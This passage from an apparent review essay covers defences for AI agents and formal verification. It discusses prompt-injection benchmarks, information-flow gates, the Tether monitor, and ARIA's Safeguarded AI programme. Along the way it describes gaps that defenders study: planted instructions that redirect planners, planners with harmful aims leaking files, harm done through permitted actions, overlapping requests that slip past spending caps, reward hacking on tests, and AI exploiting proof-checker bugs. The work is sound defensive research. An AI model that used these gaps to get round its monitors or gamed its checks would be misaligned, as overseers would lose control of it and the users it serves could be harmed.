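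This protection is not fully independent of the model. The trusted action check protects against outsiders who manipulate the planner, but it assumes that the planner has no harmful aims of its own. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which an outgoing message needs to pass only one of the two checks, so that users can deliberately share private files. A planner with harmful aims could therefore leak a file before it read anything untrusted. Requiring every message to pass the permitted flow check would prevent this, but it would also prevent the user from sharing the file with anyone new.

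The trusted base includes the labels, the policies, the checking program, and the tools, which must read and write only the data they are supposed to. The labels are easy to get wrong. For example, FIDES infers who may read an email from the addresses on it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. The operating system must also stop the agent from bypassing the gate, which is one use for verified kernels.

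In return, the world model only has to cover the tools and the data they read and write, not what the manager will do after reading the summary.

### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The task completion figures come from runs without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged.

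| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. The zero counts of successful attacks are less surprising than they would be for a filter that tries to recognise attacks, because the policies forbid what these attackers were trying to do. With the checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself.

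Many of the failures on banking tasks were by design. The user wanted the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the program couldn't tell from planted ones. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar drop in task completion for another design on the same benchmark. Turning on information-flow control stopped the last four successful attacks but lowered completion from 53% to 29%.

Better models recover some of the loss. Without policy checks, FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6 points fewer with o1, an early reasoning model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss from CaMeL-style designs will shrink further as models improve at planning and coding. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so these figures probably overstate the current loss. But a better model still can't complete a task if every way of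 doing it breaks the policy.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to restricted agents, because many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the benchmark tasks it completed, while FIDES, which asked only when a check failed, needed about 19. With no approvals allowed, the first agent completed 24% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and can take them into account, completed 59%.

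Prudentia also blocked every attack in a test of web-browsing agents. It needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent with each of four models, partly because planted text no longer distracted the agent. But the tasks were simple, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post.

### Policies that a computer can check

A gate enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong, and the mistakes can be subtle. AWS writes its policies in Cedar, a language without loops or memory, so software can turn them into formulas and prove facts about them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An edit makes the exclusion apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy allows more than the old one, such as a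 discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so it can't enforce a limit on a running total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on these rules.

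The article also describes how a spending limit can fail when requests overlap. Suppose transfers may total at most $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. A shield that caps spending must likewise count requests, or the agent can leave the shield's supposedly invariant set.

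Nikolaou and colleagues check a whole CaMeL plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a finite diagram of possible steps and searches every path. It can prove, for example, that a plan never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If some path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject a safe plan.

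Coding agents are harder to restrict because they run arbitrary commands, and a command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records what it reads, writes and tries to send. The system keeps the changes only if the policy allows every recorded action. It also over-approximates, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second file as containing data from the first.

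Tether's test policy has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write proofs of seven properties, which the proof checker Lean then verified. One property is that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs use induction, so they cover action sequences of any length.

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of coding agents, keeping only those whose actions Tether can model. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

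| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 92% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89% | 3.5% |

Tether's results are impressive, but Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on new work. Attacks are rare in practice. If one run in a thousand were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every real attack.

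The proofs also rely on Tether's record of what a command did, and nobody has proved that this record is complete. In adversarial tests, gaps in the recording let 40% of attacks succeed against the first version, but no attacks succeeded after two rounds of fixes.

### Harm through permitted actions

Sistla and colleagues found that no formal monitor can handle 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other, because judging them requires understanding the content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program could make a harmful change to it.

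FIDES has the same weakness. A planted instruction could make the second model write a false summary, which the manager would then receive from the user's own account. Costa and colleagues found attacks that changed text without breaking any policy, and didn't count them as successes. A type check can ensure that a field contains a date or an email address, but it would accept a false summary as valid text. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of incoming mail.

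An agent can do harm within numerical limits too. Suppose a shop has 10,000 orders averaging $40 and allows one full refund per order. An agent that refunds every order loses the shop $400,000 without breaking the rule. A daily cap would limit the loss, but it wouldn't help the agent decide which customers deserve a refund. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that information-flow control doesn't prevent ordinary errors, such as misunderstanding what the user wants.

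This gap matters more for more capable systems. If people read an agent's messages and act on them, the agent can indirectly do whatever it can persuade those people to do.

### The work of writing policies

Each new use needs its own labels and rules. *NOMOS* warns that when people write every gate by hand, "the bottleneck simply moves from the model to the policy engineer". Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux permission system, took around five years to develop.

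Language models can help write these rules. AWS's product turns plain English into Cedar, then checks that the result refers to real tools and contains no contradictions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that automatic translation covered substantially more of a written policy than earlier hand-coded rules on a medical benchmark. But software can't detect the mistake in a consistent rule that allows refunds of $5,000 when the owner meant $500. A person still has to read the rules and decide whether they are the right ones.

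### Narrow interfaces and the demand for broad access

Defenders of restricted interfaces can reply that many valuable tasks need only narrow access, and Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo tasks supports this. In 77 of the 97 tasks, the agent can choose its whole sequence of tool calls without looking at untrusted data. The share is 95% for workspace tasks, but only 57% for Slack and 56% for banking, where the right action more often depends on what a message or file contains.

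Longer tasks are harder to restrict because labels accumulate. Once an agent has read one secret, everything it writes afterwards may count as secret. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this *label creep* in groups of agents that share work. Dividing a task among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no arrangement stopped it. Adding agents can also add many more communication channels to monitor.

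Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a way to remove labels safely. Their simulation had no such mechanism and assumed that labels always spread, so it probably exaggerates the problem. Still, removing a label usually requires judging the content, which labels were supposed to avoid.

Commercial pressure also favours broad access. Brooker writes that people want agents because they can handle cases nobody planned for, so more flexibility makes an agent more valuable. AWS likewise argues that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model, and that constant requests for approval lead people to approve without thinking. Neither gives figures for how much access customers grant, but customers have a clear incentive to grant broad access because it saves time immediately, while the harm it makes possible may never happen.

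The case for narrow interfaces is strongest for work such as refunds, bookings and invoices, where companies already have written rules for their staff. It is weaker for a general assistant, which people buy because it can do many things. Tether shows that a formal policy can also cover an agent with broad access to a computer while blocking a modest amount of work. But an operator tired of false alarms can loosen the policy, which may leave a much weaker guarantee.

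## Proving the AI's output: verified software and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A tool gate can stop an agent from sending a program to the wrong address, but it can't establish whether the program works. To establish that, a developer can require each program to come with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts, so nobody has to verify the AI itself.

A decade ago, engineers used this arrangement to protect a helicopter from hackers, with people writing the proofs. AI systems now write such proofs in enormous quantities, and ARIA has rebuilt its Safeguarded AI programme around them. These successes are a good answer to sceptics when the thing being verified is software, but a much weaker answer when it is an agent that acts continuously.

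### What an accepted proof guarantees

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers. The specification has two conditions:

- No number in the output is larger than the one after it.
- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker confirms every step. If the checker is *sound*, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof, then a program whose proof it accepts sorts every possible list correctly. This is true whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI trying to deceive its user.

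Repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee, because a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however many are submitted. By contrast, a persistent customer can eventually get past an imperfect DNA screen.

Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that proofs are also much harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. When developers grade a model's code with tests, the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

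A bad program can still pass if the specification is too weak. Without the second condition above, a program that always returns an empty list would pass with a valid proof. Even with both conditions, an accepted program could take a century to run or copy the list to a stranger's computer, because the specification forbids neither.

### seL4 and the helicopter

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the computer, so a bug there can undo every other protection. seL4 is a small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers proved that it does what its specification requires for every input, that it enforces its access rules, and that it can keep separate groups of programs from interfering with each other. They also proved that the machine code produced by the compiler behaves the same as the original code, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

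*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the seL4 microkernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine to improve the proof tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann puts the total higher, at 27 person-years, and observes that nobody could harden a power grid at that pace.

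DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme from 2012 to 2017 to build vehicles that resist hacking. Its aircraft team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Before the work began, a *red team* of professional attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

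The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three things about it:

- No input can make the software misuse its memory, which rules out many common attacks.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

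The red team got the complete source code and design documents, and six weeks to break in wirelessly. It failed.

In the second, harder round, seL4 divided a computer on each aircraft into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux with unverified camera software. The red team had full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so it could run any program there. In one test, it attacked from that partition during a quadcopter flight. It destroyed the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

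This is the closest precedent for containing a capable AI system. Nobody proved anything about the programs in the Linux partition, and very skilled attackers were trying to make them do harm. The guarantee came from a much smaller amount of verified code around them. But the guarantee held partly because the aircraft could fly without the camera software. If the flight controller had relied on the camera to steer, the attackers could have fed it false images without leaving their partition.

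In the last phase, the researchers added a *geofence*, a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. It worked even when a maintenance worker had loaded hostile software or a camera had arrived with it installed.

DARPA limited the scope of these results by assuming that the hardware was correct and ruling out physical tampering. Radio jamming can still stop messages from arriving. The proofs Fisher and colleagues describe are also about software, so none shows that the helicopter will stay stable in a gust. The published account comes from people who ran or worked at DARPA. Six weeks without a break-in isn't a proof, although the attackers had every advantage except physical access to the aircraft.

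Proofs of this kind do fail when an assumption is false. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output means the same as the code it was given. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle part that they had found in every other compiler.

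### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million programme didn't start with software. Dalrymple's original thesis from early 2024 proposed a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control *cyber-physical* systems, such as power grids, in which software and physical processes affect each other. The workflow had four stages:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the environment and a safety specification. People audit every change.
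2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that, from every plausible starting condition, the chance of an unsafe outcome is below a set limit.
4. A formally verified checker examines the proof. If it accepts, the operator deploys the network.

One sample specification required the AI controller to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

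The sceptic's argument applied more strongly to this plan than to HACMS, because the proof in stage 3 is about a neural network acting in a physical environment. Dalrymple allowed alternatives, including a system with a runtime check and a backup controller. He also restricted the first applications to systems that scientists already understand and can measure, and that are difficult mainly because they have many components. This restriction would exclude most of the biology behind DNA screening.

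Dalrymple's even more ambitious political goal was to persuade governments and companies to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought they might agree if the approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

| Date | What ARIA did |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Published the gatekeeper thesis |
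| April 2025 | Had nine teams working on applications |
| November 2025 | Announced that it had stopped an £18 million competition to develop the machine-learning part |
| First half of 2026 | Dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications and moved the focus to cybersecurity |
| By 30 April 2026 | Replaced Dalrymple with Ammann as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser |
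| May 2026 | Published a new thesis about tools for AI-written proofs |
| Later in 2026 | Funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) is the source for the nine teams, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) is the source for the change of director.

### Why ARIA moved to software

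In the new thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into proof tools that any AI model can use. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

According to Dalrymple, the first decision began shortly before applications closed, when he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. He thought that general AI models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills, so paying a dedicated team to develop them had lost much of its value. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they were continuing, and they stopped.

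ARIA gives a related explanation on its programme page for the later move away from physical systems. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available. They did, so protection against cyberattacks became more urgent. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries.

ARIA did not cite the verification gap as a reason for any of these changes. Ammann's doubts about conventional proofs for a neural grid controller are part of her argument for learned certificates, which the programme still supports. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates as active, and the new thesis keeps physical control as a later goal.

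So the change of course is poor evidence that verified neural control is impossible. Nothing ARIA has published suggests that it lost faith in the technical plan, though an organisation that had lost faith might prefer to give other reasons.

The cancelled machine-learning work, however, was supposed to produce a learned controller for a complex simulated system, with proven safety bounds and better performance than uncertified controllers. That would have directly tested the sceptic's first two premises, and ARIA now has no comparable test planned.

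Success in cybersecurity wouldn't show that AI controllers for physical systems can be verified. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. On a power grid, it could guarantee that unauthorized commands never reach the control system, but not that the grid's own controller will keep the power on. Engineers can specify the first property in terms of messages, but the second requires a model of generators, weather and demand.

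Software is still a sensible place to start. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that attackers have a structural advantage because defenders must secure every entry point. AI makes this worse by finding bugs quickly. Ammann says one of those bugs had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once, so defenders don't have to find each one before an attacker does.

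The teams must build components good enough for real use, state their assumptions, and work in eight-week cycles with a red team attacking what they produce. The call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. One aim of the eight projects is software that confines AI agents, much as seL4 confined its red team. Verified software could therefore make shields and tool gates more reliable, even if nobody ever verifies an agent.

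### How much AI can now prove

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with the company Theorem. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains the method. The libraries already had *fuzzing* tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not try them all.

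The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude prepared fixes for them, including one for a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library, that caused it to write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. The seL4 team wrote 480,000 lines in 11 person-years, and at that rate the proofs would take about 4,100 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because AI-written proofs may be wordier and most of these show only that a program handles memory safely, while seL4's proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. But Claude also proved that one important piece of software, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published standard, which is a stronger property than memory safety.

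These results go against advice from HACMS, where Fisher and colleagues recommended writing code and proof together because verifying existing code was so much harder. Anthropic's libraries already existed, and their programmers hadn't written them to be easy to verify.

Other groups have used AI on different kinds of software and hardware:

- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program, including the standard library code built into it. Experts guided the AI models that helped to produce it.
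- Harmonic, an AI company, used its agent Aristotle to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and to prove that a faster version gives the same results. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, also mentions a start-up that is building a formal model of the language that Nvidia's graphics processors run, so that people can prove programs for them correct.
- The developers of the proof checker Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

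A 2025 benchmark gives some idea of how much the choice of proof language matters. Ammann reports that standard models produced verified code from a specification for 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These figures are old and probably understate what current models can do.

Mathematics has moved just as quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, reports that around 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had any Lean code, because of a sign error. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

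Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), several of them prominent Lean experts, agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof. But they want a coordinated effort and warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

Finding the proof was the most laborious part of traditional verification, and it now takes far less work than it did a short time ago. The effort that went into verifying seL4 is therefore no longer good evidence that verified software can't scale.

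### Reading the theorem

A checked proof is only useful to someone who knows what it proves. Among 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main result.

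Small slips can also change a statement. Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and Xena gives this version that looks right at a glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, because it makes the statement false and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Many bad programs satisfy the sorting specification with one condition missing, and an AI may find one of them easier to verify than a correct program.

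Some statements are too long to check quickly. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved a famous classification theorem about *finite simple groups*, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Checking that the theorem is stated correctly would require reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is correct.

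Software specifications have the same problem, and often there is no textbook to check them against. Fisher and colleagues note that a compiler's correctness can be defined in one sentence, since its output must mean the same as its input, but nobody can describe a correct kernel concisely. They suggest this is one reason the seL4 kernel took so much more effort than the CompCert compiler.

Anthropic's conversion of existing tests is a clever way round this, but it works mainly because "never crashes" means much the same for every library. It wouldn't produce a specification for a payroll system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells help with this, though Ammann reaches a similar view from a funder's position. They describe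 how an Anthropic engineer had an AI model formalise some existing code, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They count this as a success at finding bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is now correct.

### Hardware, models and the checker

A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor. CompCert's bugs show that such models can contain errors, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't fix them. Anthropic's proofs are about code for RISC-V processors, while most desktop computers and servers use other kinds. Someone who runs the same library on an x86 machine runs different instructions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Leip's project targets x86 for that reason, although the x86 instruction set is harder to model.

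A proof about software cannot prevent a chip from overheating or an intruder from opening the case. Hardware verification can extend the guarantee to a chip's design, but the guarantee still depends on the factory making the chip correctly.

The proof checker's reliability matters more as AI systems search harder for proofs. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, the kind of fault that could let it accept a false theorem. People writing proofs by hand might never find such a fault, but an AI that makes millions of attempts and earns a reward for each accepted proof is much more likely to. Ammann lists proof checkers among the targets worth verifying. An easier precaution is to run each proof through several checkers written by different teams, since one may reject an invalid proof that another accepts.

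Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic used AI to write a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that runs to 13 million lines. It asked Xena's writer to look at the result, but his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the files in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling AI-written code could in theory delete his data. The "small trusted checker" therefore must run somewhere secure, which adds the sandbox to the trusted base.

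Developers still benefit, because they used to need both a good specification and years of expert labour to prove that software met it. Now the specification may be most of the work, and people can read and debate it without understanding the proof.

### Finished work and continuous action

Programs and chip designs are convenient to verify because they do nothing until somebody uses them. A checker can take a week to verify a compression library, and the only harm is the delay. If the proof fails, the old library stays in place.

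There is no such pause when an agent acts continuously. The cruise controller issues ten commands a second, so each command would need its own proof within a tenth of a second. The proof would also have to show that the car can stay safe after the command, which depends on what the driver ahead does next. An output check that does this is a shield, and like any other shield it needs a model of the plant.

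To avoid verifying a neural network, Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing it with verified code, which the AI could write before the car moves. The HACMS geofence was a verified program of this type, though people wrote it. The proof still requires the plant's equations if the specification is about where the car ends up.

Plans are an intermediate case. A delivery schedule or a sequence of grid adjustments is finished before anyone acts on it, so a program can first check it against a formal model. Ammann wants planning tools whose recommendations carry such guarantees. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy and weakens as events depart from the plan. For scientific models, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness, since there is no known correct model of the climate or economy to compare them with.

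The email agent could hold each message for an hour while a checker examined it, but there would still be no formal definition of an honest or helpful message to check against. In a negotiation, an offer that is sensible on its own can also lead to disaster, depending on how the other side replies.

Defenders of output proofs can fairly reply that much valuable AI work does end in a checkable product. AI already writes large amounts of software, and society would be much safer if that software came with proofs. Developers could also let their most capable systems interact only with a proof checker, and accept only the outputs it verifies.

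That last step depends on people choosing to use AI in that way. The original gatekeeper plan also depended on this. A proof about a compression library does not limit what the model that wrote it does when another customer connects it to a browser and a bank account. ARIA now expects powerful models to be openly available, and most buyers will want to use them for more than verified code.
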